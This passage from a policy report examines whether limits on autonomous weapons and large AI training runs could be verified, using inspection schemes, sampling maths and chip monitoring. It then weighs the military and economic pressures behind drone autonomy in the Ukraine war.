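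The entry for recognition would change if large models proved necessary for reliable targeting. Engineers could test this by running two small recognition models on the same drone, one trained alone and one distilled from a frontier model, and comparing how often each picks the wrong object in terrain that neither has seen. If the distilled model had a large advantage that grew with each new generation of frontier models, the entry would move from "untouched" to "slowed", while a small advantage would confirm the present entry.

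For decision support, the most useful evidence would be a comparison of target lists that the same analysts produced with old and new models, including how many targets were wrong. The Pentagon's move away from Claude won't provide that comparison if another frontier model takes over the work. The entry for ground robots depends on how developers overcome their shortage of data. The cap would stop the most capable ground robots if developers need training runs above 10^24 FLOP to do this, but it would hardly slow them if small models trained on better recordings are enough.

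## Could compliance be verified?

A government that obeys limits on weapons or AI training will want evidence that its rivals do too, and verification is the process of gathering that evidence. *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers tools that deter cheating as well as tools that detect it. A method can therefore be useful without catching every violation, as long as cheats run a serious risk of being caught.

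Some treaties have no inspections. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, cite the ban on blinding lasers as one that states respect anyway. They expect autonomous weapons to be harder to control, because some could be so valuable that armies would prepare them in secret. Inspectors' options for dealing with that depend on which claim they are checking.

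| Claim | What an inspector would see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| This weapon has no autonomous mode | Its body, sensors and radio, and its code if the owner agrees | A mode that arrives later in an update |
| A person approved this attack | A stored record of the operator's screen and commands | Attacks by unregistered weapons |
| The army keeps to a maximum number | Vehicles in depots and on satellite images | Undeclared stocks |
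| This training run stayed below the threshold | Chips, power use and logs | Work on undeclared chips or spread over many sites |

### Searching a weapon for an autonomous mode

The outside of a weapon reveals little about its software. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) notes that a machine with neither a cockpit nor a radio link to an operator is presumably autonomous. But a machine with a radio link may still be able to attack without using it.

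Nuclear inspectors had an easier job in this respect because they could use physical measurements, and no instrument gives a comparable reading for software. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

Inspectors would therefore need the army to hand over the weapon's source code. They would look for any way that the weapon could go from recognising a target to attacking it without a person's approval, and would then have to confirm that the weapon runs that code. Gubrud warns that even clearly written software can be hard to interpret, and that an army might deliberately obscure or encrypt it.

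Recognition networks pose another problem, because they consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for interpreting these numbers cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This may matter less than it seems, because inspectors need to know whether the network's output can trigger an attack without human involvement, and ordinary code usually controls that. They don't need to know how the network recognises a tank.

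Compliance would be hard to verify because a drone with terminal guidance already contains most of what it would need to attack by itself. Gubrud and Altmann think that making such a weapon autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option, and expect armies to reject attempts to check as too intrusive.

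Observers could watch tests instead. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive trials under autonomous control, and that an army could hardly conceal large ones. Satellites might show dozens of drones manoeuvring over a test range, and radio receivers might reveal whether anyone was sending them commands. This could expose a new swarm programme before the weapons reached the troops.

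Tests are much worse at proving compliance than at revealing violations. An army could show observers drones that always waited for approval, while leaving a mode that attacks without approval switched off. It could also do much of its testing in simulators. And if the treaty allowed autonomous attacks on radars and warships, as the ICRC's proposal would, large autonomous trials would be legal, and observers would have to work out what the targets on the range represented.

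### Sampling 300 drones, or 3,000

Nobody could examine every drone in a large army, so inspectors would take a sample. Suppose an army owns 100,000 drones and 1 percent of them carry prohibited software. If inspectors choose *n* drones at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the offending drones is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*

If 1 percent of the drones carry the software, inspectors who check a random sample of 300 have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only 0.1 percent carry it, they need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. The size of the total stock hardly affects these numbers as long as it is much larger than the sample.

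Random sampling is therefore good at detecting widespread cheating but poor at detecting a small secret force. In this army, 0.1 percent is 100 drones, which might be enough for a massacre. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre in Uppsala, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Examining a drone differs from visiting a reactor, but a treaty organisation would need a comparable number of examinations for one sample from one army.

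The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise the prohibited software when they examine a drone that has it. If they miss it half the time, they must examine twice as many drones, about 600 in the first case and 6,000 in the second.

A more serious assumption is that the inspectors can choose from the whole stock. An army with 100 illegal drones would keep them somewhere else, so inspectors sampling the declared stock would not find any. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

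Even an honest declaration and a perfect sample would show only what software the drones were running when they were inspected. If inspectors examined 3,000 drones and found nothing, the army could install a new version of the software on all 100,000 the next day. Scharre and Lamberth regard this as a central weakness of inspections, because an army can update software far faster than it can build missiles or enrichment plants.

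Surprise visits would help if the army installed the update on every drone in peacetime, because examining a single drone could expose it. But the army could keep the update on a server until a war began, and inspectors would find nothing in the drones before then.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that better technology might solve this, either by monitoring software continuously for changes or by building the restriction into hardware. A sealed device could report that a drone's software had changed without disclosing the new code. However, armies have good reasons to change drone software often, such as to counter a new kind of jamming. Inspectors would have to decide after each report whether they needed to examine the drones again.

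A hardware lock could prevent the warhead from arming until the drone received an approval signal. An update could not remove the lock, so it would be more durable than a rule in software. But the lock would accept the same signal whether it came from a person or from another computer.

### Records of human approval

Gubrud and Altmann avoid the search for a hidden mode by checking attacks instead of weapons. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, and their treaty would require a person to select each target and decide on each attack. For every attack with a remotely operated weapon, the army would have to be able to show afterwards that somebody had done so. The scheme would work like this:

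1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key with an identity code, and the weapon does not work without them.
2. The control console stores what the operator saw, the commands she gave and a video of her hands on the controls.
3. Software turns the part of this record around the attack command into a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a seal. If anyone later alters even one bit of the record, the hash no longer matches.
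4. A sealed device stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because every party knows how its hardware and software work.
5. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
6. Inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the hashes. The army keeps the full records.
7. If another country alleges that an attack was autonomous, the treaty organisation asks for the record and checks it against the hash. The command must have come before the shot.

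The army discloses almost nothing in normal times, which is the great advantage. The hashes are meaningless to anyone who steals them, and the weapon's code remains secret. Gubrud would add some routine checks of randomly chosen records, so that an army could not prepare only for attacks that were likely to cause complaints.

Gubrud and Altmann offered the scheme as initial thinking, and parts of it fit today's weapons badly. The hash proves that nobody changed a record after the attack, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. An army could film an operator pretending to choose a target that software had already chosen. Staging thousands of such videos at the right moments would be difficult and would require many people to keep quiet, so this weakness is probably tolerable.

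Lost evidence is harder to deal with. Many small attack drones destroy themselves when they hit the target, which would destroy the second box too. Jamming may also cut the link before the console can send anything to that box. A treaty organisation would have to accept some missing records to avoid accusing armies that had done nothing wrong. But an army that had launched autonomous attacks could then blame jamming for its own missing records.

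Unregistered weapons would have no boxes, so to accuse an army of using them, investigators would need other evidence, such as wreckage, witnesses or intercepted communications. They might have to collect it on a battlefield.

The scheme would also need changes to work for a two-tier treaty, which would allow some autonomous attacks within limits. The army could seal the mission order before launch and later compare it with the weapon's log. If someone recovered the log, this would show whether a commander had set the limits and whether the weapon had stayed within them.

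### Counting vehicles and sharing reviews

Inspectors would not need to examine any software to verify a limit on the number of armed uncrewed vehicles. They could count the vehicles at declared bases and attach a tamper-proof tag to each. Any untagged vehicle they found later would prove a violation, even if they did not know how many others existed.

Gubrud and Altmann think a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, because most such vehicles have no room for a person. Their argument is convincing for warships, jets and tanks, but much less so for the small civil drones that soldiers arm near the front. An army can store these drones in any shed and may not arm them until the day before an attack.

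Scharre and Lamberth would consider limiting small drones as a class, as well as restricting other traits that outsiders can measure and armies cannot easily change, such as weight, endurance and payload. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds observable behaviour to this list, and Shugart's rules for encounters at sea would regulate that too. But such rules do not restrict software, so an army could obey a limit of 10,000 armed drones and still make all of them autonomous.

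Governments could also open their national weapons reviews to one another. A visiting official might read the legal opinion, the test plan and a summary of the results in a guarded room, without taking copies. She could check whether the army had tested the weapon among civilian vehicles and what conditions the lawyers had attached. The US Senate bill would require records of target selection and failures, which could also help her, although the bill does not provide for sharing them with foreign officials.

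Such visits would show whether another country took its reviews seriously, but they would reveal little about cheating. The host would choose which reviews to open, and a government hiding a weapon would also hide its review of that weapon.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Most of these methods would work better if inspectors could go anywhere and read everything, but governments seldom allow it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency–security trade-off. They argue that a deal must be transparent enough to reveal cheating but secure enough that the monitoring side does not gain a dangerous military advantage from what it learns.

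Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. One state is tempted to arm in secret, and another rewards it for refraining. If a small discount for delay is left out, the first state keeps the deal only when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward for compliance the deal can support, *G* is what the state would gain from having the weapon instead of being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

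Monitoring must be more likely to expose a secret effort when a state can arm faster. With invented values of 30 for *S*, 100 for *G* and 1 for *k*, an effort with a 10 percent chance of success in each period requires monitoring with at least a 22 percent chance of exposing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required chance of exposure rises to 54 percent.

Autonomous weapons are probably harder to monitor than even this suggests. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state cannot arm much before its rival has time to react, which may not hold if a software update can reach every drone overnight. They also assume that everyone learns immediately when a state has succeeded in arming, because the state wants to use its new strength in bargaining. But an army might prefer to keep an autonomous mode secret until it needs it.

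In the model, two rivals could always agree on enough monitoring if it revealed only whether a state was arming. Agreement is difficult because inspectors also learn other things. It is most difficult for weapons that are small, quick to make, spread over many sites and similar to civilian goods, since inspectors then have to look closely in many places. Small drones have all four properties. An inspector who reads a drone's code to rule out an autonomous mode might also learn how it resists jamming and which decoys fool it, and her government could use that knowledge in a war.

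Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for about 40 percent of military spending over the past two centuries. Officials in all three worried about exposing secrets. But a government's stated fear of inspection doesn't prove that inspection would harm it, because officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can also cite secrecy. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders decided that their own military opposed inspections more to hide its waste and incompetence than to protect its strength.

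Türkiye showed this fear in September 2026, when it refused to accept any duty to share source code or training data. It wanted its objection on record even though the Geneva report set up no inspections. According to the United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate defended legitimate research and industry in the same sentence, so the concern seems to be commercial as well as military.

If other arms producers take the same position, inspectors will not be able to read weapons software. They could still collect Gubrud and Altmann's hashes, count vehicles and watch tests, none of which requires source code. Türkiye did not say whether it would accept these measures.

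Coe and Vaynman suggest that governments could reduce the trade-off by using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that party, but the United States reportedly used UN inspectors in Iraq to spy. Better satellites and sensors also help by reducing the need for visits. A narrow instrument may work too, like the sensor at a missile factory that detected banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The equivalent for drones would be a tool that proved something about a drone's software without revealing the software itself. Scharre and Lamberth treat such a tool as a future advance.

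### Why data centres are easier to watch

A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, housed in buildings that use a lot of electricity and need cooling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls such a run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is finished. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory. A drone workshop, by contrast, can fit in a garage and needs only parts that shops sell by the million.

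Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This could start immediately. Future chips might also report their own location. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and estimate its distance from how long the reply took. Each chip would identify itself with a secret key, so a thief who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere it wasn't.

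Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which a data centre declares all its work and verifiers repeat parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the available computing time, too little remains for a prohibited run.

Even a small margin of error could hide a prohibited run. A centre with 10,000 chips has about 7.3 million chip-hours a month. If verifiers could account for all but 100,000 of them, or 1.4 percent, the unexplained hours would total 300,000 after three months. By the figures in MIRI's draft, a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 hours on H100 chips.

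Another method would limit the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, but chips answering users' questions only have to send out text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

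### Six layers, mostly unfinished

The most detailed plan for checking large-scale AI is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. It divides the task into checking that declared work is what its owner claims and checking for undeclared work. It draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six layers of evidence.

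| Layer | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Nobody can yet fully verify the chips' design and software, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Suitable taps, methods of analysis and trusted computers |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus repeats of declared work | Tests for faked code and data, and tamper-proof enclosures |
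| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted signals and hacked computers | Other countries may not be able to confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues believe that any one layer could verify compliance on its own if states implemented it fully, and that using several would compensate for failures in any of them. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But these answers are still far from being devices that can withstand a hostile government, and they expect cheats to be able to get around the three technical layers until much more research is done.

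The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready. They would also suit weapons, since programmers have to write an autonomous mode and soldiers have to learn to use it. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations. A project that only a few loyal people knew about could still stay secret, especially in a country that punishes leaks harshly.

Scher and Thiergart agree that most technical methods need years of development. In 2024 they thought that one device could be ready for existing chips in under two years. A secure processor next to an AI chip would compare the chip's memory with the declared work, perhaps inside an enclosure that destroyed the chip if anybody tampered with it. As they point out, inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more physical access, but Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse that access.

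These plans also cover less than enforcing MIRI's draft would require. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months provide about ten times the computation that the draft allows for a single run. Inspectors enforcing the draft would have to detect much smaller runs and also monitor sites with only 17 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheating government might spread a run over many modest sites, and that even fairly small data centres would therefore need monitoring.

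Inspecting data centres could also expose secrets. Daley points out that a monitor who checks a training run may learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better AI would help monitors find violations, but it would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking data. A government that feared this would release less, its rival would become more suspicious and demand more access, and the government's fear would grow. Daley wants systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what the monitor kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

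Verifying large training runs is more promising than verifying autonomous weapons, but it would miss most of those weapons because their software takes little computation to train.

### Trials that would settle the matter

Engineers could test methods for verifying limits on weapons before any state signed a treaty. One team would play a cheating army with a few thousand drones. It could hide an autonomous mode in some of them, update the software after inspections, stage videos of operators and blame missing records on jamming. A second team would act as inspectors, at first with only hashes, tags and surprise visits, and later with access to the code as well. A third team would use the inspectors' notes to try to defeat the drones.

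The organisers would count how many autonomous attacks the inspectors caught and how many human-approved attacks they wrongly classed as autonomous. They would also compare the third team's success with that of a similar team without the notes, which would directly measure the military disadvantage of being inspected. If the inspectors caught most violations without seeing the code, and their notes gave the third team no advantage, governments could no longer claim that a rule on human approval was impossible to verify. If the inspectors succeeded only when they could see the code, such a rule could not be verified on Türkiye's terms.

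The equivalent trial for AI would be to hide a prohibited training run in a working data centre and have inspectors look for it using sensors, network taps and compute accounting. They would have to find it before the run ended because, as Daley notes, an alarm comes too late once somebody has finished and copied the model. The trial should also include a run spread over many small sites, since a real cheat would probably try that.

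Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the verification methods. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, and that the tests be openly funded and independently repeated. Scientists similarly spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before states adopted the test-ban treaty of 1996, but AI changes too quickly to allow that much time.

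No trial can determine how much risk is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Daley says both numbers were political judgements. Governments should therefore decide before the trial what counts as passing, including the smallest violation inspectors must find and how quickly they must find it. Otherwise, opponents of an agreement could raise the standard after every good result.

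## How strong are the military and economic pressures?

Even a limit that inspectors could verify would fail if governments believed that obeying it would put them at too great a disadvantage. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how strong the pressure to break such a limit would be, because both armies fly enormous numbers of drones and are making them more autonomous. Most of the figures on these drones come from ministries, manufacturers and soldiers with an interest in the result. The figures also concern terminal guidance far more often than weapons that choose their own targets, and public debate often confuses the two.

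The most common weapon in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its video feed and usually crashes into the target. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, and the army was using over 200,000 a month.

Soldiers and engineers give several reasons for leaving more work to software. Jammers cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, trained pilots are scarce, machines react faster than people, and a large attack may involve more drones than anyone has operators for.

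### Jamming

An FPV pilot needs one radio signal to receive video from the drone and another to send commands. A jammer near the target drowns out both with noise that gets stronger as the drone approaches, and the ground may block them when the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot most needs it.

Terminal guidance can cover those last metres without the link. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* (2026) describes an attack on Russian drone operators in abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Russian jamming defeated two ordinary drones. A third pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance, while his navigator compared its picture with a map and confirmed the building. The pilot flipped a switch, and the drone dived, lost its link but still hit the wall. It is unclear whether the strike hurt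 anyone.

The most quoted figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews and covers the war up to the end of 2024. It estimates that drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two.

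Those rates make terminal guidance very cheap. An FPV drone costs about $400, according to Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost*, and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives $50 to $100 for a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. With the middle of each CSIS range and the dearer module, the cost per hit is:

- without guidance: $400 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $2,700
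- with guidance: $500 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $670

The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only from 15 to 19 percent, so the conclusion holds even if the reported hit rates are considerably exaggerated. They may be somewhat exaggerated, because CSIS did not compare the same crews on the same targets, and its interviewees counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success. The Fourth Law itself claims only two to four times as many hits for about 10 percent more money, and Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent tests. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that all of the first ten test launches hit, but a module with a true hit rate of 80 percent would have about a one in nine chance of hitting all ten.

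Ukraine's defence ministry ran a larger trial in September 2026 with Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Companies needed two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven passed. If every company's module hit half the time, the chance of six or more passing would be only about 6 percent. The modules as a group therefore probably hit more often than not, at least on a test range. The published scenario does not mention jamming or civilian vehicles.

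Adoption of AI-enhanced drones has been fast but started from almost nothing. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to Trench Art, AI terminal guidance spread widely among FPV drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that Ukraine's Ministry of Defense claims a tenfold rise in hits with AI guidance between January and September 2026, but the ministry does not give the starting number. Drones that people fly all the way to the target still cause most of the casualties, according to VTC News.

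In nearly all these cases, a person has already chosen the target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* makes this point about The Fourth Law's module, and KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes Ukrainian military AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop". Jamming therefore explains why armies want software that finishes an attack, but it is a much weaker explanation for wanting software that chooses the target, except where the link fails before the pilot can see one.

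A weapons expert told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards an area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct the drones onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no person confirms those targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva characterisation.

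### The fibre-optic alternative

Armies also counter jamming with drones that a human controls until impact through a thin fibre-optic cable. The drone unwinds the cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the picture and commands that would otherwise travel by radio, so jammers cannot interrupt them and hills do not block them.

Ukraine and Russia both widely use drones controlled through fibre-optic cable. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share at 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's, but doesn't explain how they were counted. Robotics Press' *Conflict Assessment* (2026), also not a strong source, gives a practical range of 5 to 10 kilometres before the cable's weight and drag become prohibitive. If the shares are even roughly right, armies fighting under the heaviest jamming in the world have kept many pilots connected to their drones.

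Fibre-optic control therefore weakens the claim that jamming makes autonomous weapons inevitable. It works best close to the front, where soldiers and vehicles are densest. But it cannot reach a supply road 100 miles away, it still needs one pilot per drone, and the drone has to carry cable in place of more explosives or batteries. Terminal guidance also needs a pilot but avoids the other drawbacks, so the two methods will probably coexist.

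### Pilots, speed and numbers

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes replacing people in direct combat as the Ukrainian military's central goal. New operators can learn to use drones with autonomous functions in thirty minutes to a day, while learning to fly by hand takes many hours of practice. According to CSIS, these functions also let a pilot who launches ten drones a day hit seven or eight targets instead of one or two.

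Remote control relieves much of the same shortage, because it keeps soldiers out of range even if it doesn't reduce the number needed. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder warns that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", since people manually steered every machine in an all-robot assault near Lyptsi in December 2024.

Speed is the least convincing reason for autonomy in the Ukraine war, at least for attacks on ground targets. In *Ukraine’s Drone War*, Kasapoğlu describes a battle "fought at machine speed", but FPV drones often fly for minutes to reach their targets, and a pilot who takes five seconds to confirm a vehicle seldom loses it. Speed is a much stronger reason in defence against incoming missiles and drones, which is why the Phalanx gun system has had an automatic mode for decades.

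A large attack creates a shortage of operators, but one approval can cover several drones. British companies built a swarm of eight quadcopters in four months with Ukrainian advice, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Izvestia Kyiv. Two drones scouted ahead, the rest tracked a mock armoured column, and the swarm simulated an attack only after a human operator approved it. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check each target could approve 120 targets an hour. That would be enough for most battles if the communications link held, though the operator might start approving whatever the software proposed.

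All four reasons support more automation, but of different kinds. The evidence for terminal guidance is strong. The evidence for weapons that choose their own targets is strongest in air defence and long-range strikes, but no published figures show how many more hits an army gets when software chooses the targets.

### Claims of fully autonomous attacks

A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces of Libya's recognised government had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating fighters in 2020, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The report is evidence that a weapon with this capability was present in Libya, but the panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had attacked without that link or had killed anybody. Libya is the best-known of several cases that newspapers have announced as the first killing by an autonomous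 weapon.

The evidence for a Ukrainian test in 2024 is also thin. New Scientist published the claim on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. HuffPost Greece (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovsky, a drone maker who supplied the technology, said ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front near Chasiv Yar and then attacked whatever their software found. Crews later sent piloted drones and concluded that the quadcopters had killed a couple of soldiers and hit a truck. There is no recording of the attacks, and Kokhanovsky did not oversee the test. Tyson's headline, *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), states the deaths as fact, while *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) adds "if confirmed".

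There is better evidence for the V2U, a Russian drone used in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian analysts who took captured V2Us apart found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough computing power to recognise targets. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that V2Us have selected targets independently and coordinated in groups using visual markings. This is good evidence of capability, although the analysts work for one side in the war.

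Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that his country had also tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

The best-documented deaths occurred at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that the newspaper collected:

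- The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them emitted radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs.
- The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read which kinds of object the software was supposed to recognise and attack.

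The investigators were all Ukrainian, and the newspaper's photographs show the computers from two drones other than the one that killed the civilians. The case is still much stronger than the earlier ones because it is based on hardware and code that others could examine.

Even so, it is a poor example of a machine deciding whom to kill. Russian operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and the software apparently chose a propane tank there as its target. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A navigation failure therefore caused the deaths. Russia could also argue that the Geneva text exempts the drone, because people had determined the specific target and the software only picked the point of impact. Ukraine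 could answer that the drone was searching for any propane tank.

The great majority of drones in the war in Ukraine still attack targets that a person has selected. Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, "for example in Ukraine", which is true if trials and the V2U drone count as deployment.

### Cheap parts and Chinese supply

Armies do not have to pay to develop most of the technology. CSIS found that Ukrainian firms train small recognition models on small datasets and rely heavily on free, publicly available software. Civilian customers have already paid to develop the cameras, batteries and processors. As delivery drones and warehouse robots get cheaper, so do autonomous weapons, whether or not any government spends more on military research.

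The Jetson Orin, the Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia case, shows how hard this trade is to stop. Nvidia sells it to students, developers and start-ups, and the cheapest version costs $249. According to Tom's Hardware, American export controls cover data-centre chips but not modules like this one, and Ukrainian investigators have found it in four families of Russian weapons. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that resellers do. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the one found in a Russian cruise missile dates from March 2025, long after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

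The Russian and Ukrainian armies both depend on China for components. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Russia's V2U drone contains Western chips alongside Chinese parts, including motors and batteries. China has banned the sale of important drone and electronic components to Ukraine, and the ban has encouraged Ukrainian firms to make their own.

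In principle, this gives Beijing more power to slow the race than any treaty conference has. It could restrict the supply of motors and batteries to all buyers. But it would lose sales, and buyers would build factories elsewhere, as they have begun to do, and those factories would then need orders.

### Budgets, investors and exports

The United States is the most open about its spending. In 2025 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, the first time it gave them a separate budget line. Much of the request is for systems that are neither lethal nor fully autonomous. A programme called Drone Dominance buys cheap attack drones through a series of competitions. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet* gives the planned orders for the next three rounds as 60,000, 100,000 and 150,000 drones, with the maximum price falling to $2,300 per drone by the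 last round. That last order would cost at most $345 million, and Ukraine would use up that many drones in less than a month.

China publishes a single defence budget, about 1.9 trillion yuan for 2026, and doesn't reveal how much goes to autonomous weapons. It showed uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines at a parade in September 2025, but observers can learn little from a parade about what the software can do. American officers therefore have to estimate both the spending and the capabilities, and cautious officers will estimate high.

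The European Union created a €150 billion loan fund for weapons in 2025, with drones among its priorities, and Britain has promised £4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Swedish drone with NATO backing chose a target inside an area that a person had drawn on a map, and bombed it. This was only a test, but it counts as an autonomous attack under the Geneva characterisation. European funding can be slow to arrive. The company behind the British swarm had flown more than 200 tests and was still waiting for a funding decision, because the defence ministry and the Treasury could not agree on an investment plan.

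Private investors add to the pressure. In June 2025 they put $2.5 billion into Anduril, an American arms firm that specialises in autonomous systems, and €600 million into its German counterpart Helsing. Targeting software costs a great deal to develop but almost nothing to copy, so each sale to another army is nearly pure profit. Such firms have a strong interest in exports and in rules loose enough to allow them.

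Drone makers already have an export market. The Turkish company Baykar says it earns about 90 percent of its revenue abroad, mostly from piloted drones. Israel long ago sold the Harpy to several countries, including China and India. Ukraine now has years of battlefield video that rivals cannot easily copy, and it has opened this data to British companies for training drone software, as Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

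The effect of these interests on policy is hard to measure. Ukraine would want terminal guidance even if nobody could profit from it. Commercial pressure probably matters more in countries at peace, where daily losses don't force the decision and a company can persuade a ministry that it is falling behind.

### A $35,000 drone and a $4 million missile

Air defence shows most clearly how costs push armies towards automation. Robotics Press puts the price of an Iranian Shahed-type long-range drone at $20,000 to $50,000, and that of a PAC-3 interceptor missile at about $4 million. If the drone costs $35,000, the midpoint of that range, the defender's missile costs about 114 times as much as the attacker's drone.

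Defenders have responded with interceptor drones. The Ukrainian F7 LITAVR costs 83,000 hryvnias, or about $1,860 at the September 2026 exchange rate, and has terminal guidance. After the operator confirms the target and presses a button, the interceptor flies to it by itself. If such interceptors succeed one time in three, each destroyed Shahed costs the defender about $5,600, a sixth of what the attacker paid. Even with one success in eighteen, the defender would spend less than the attacker.

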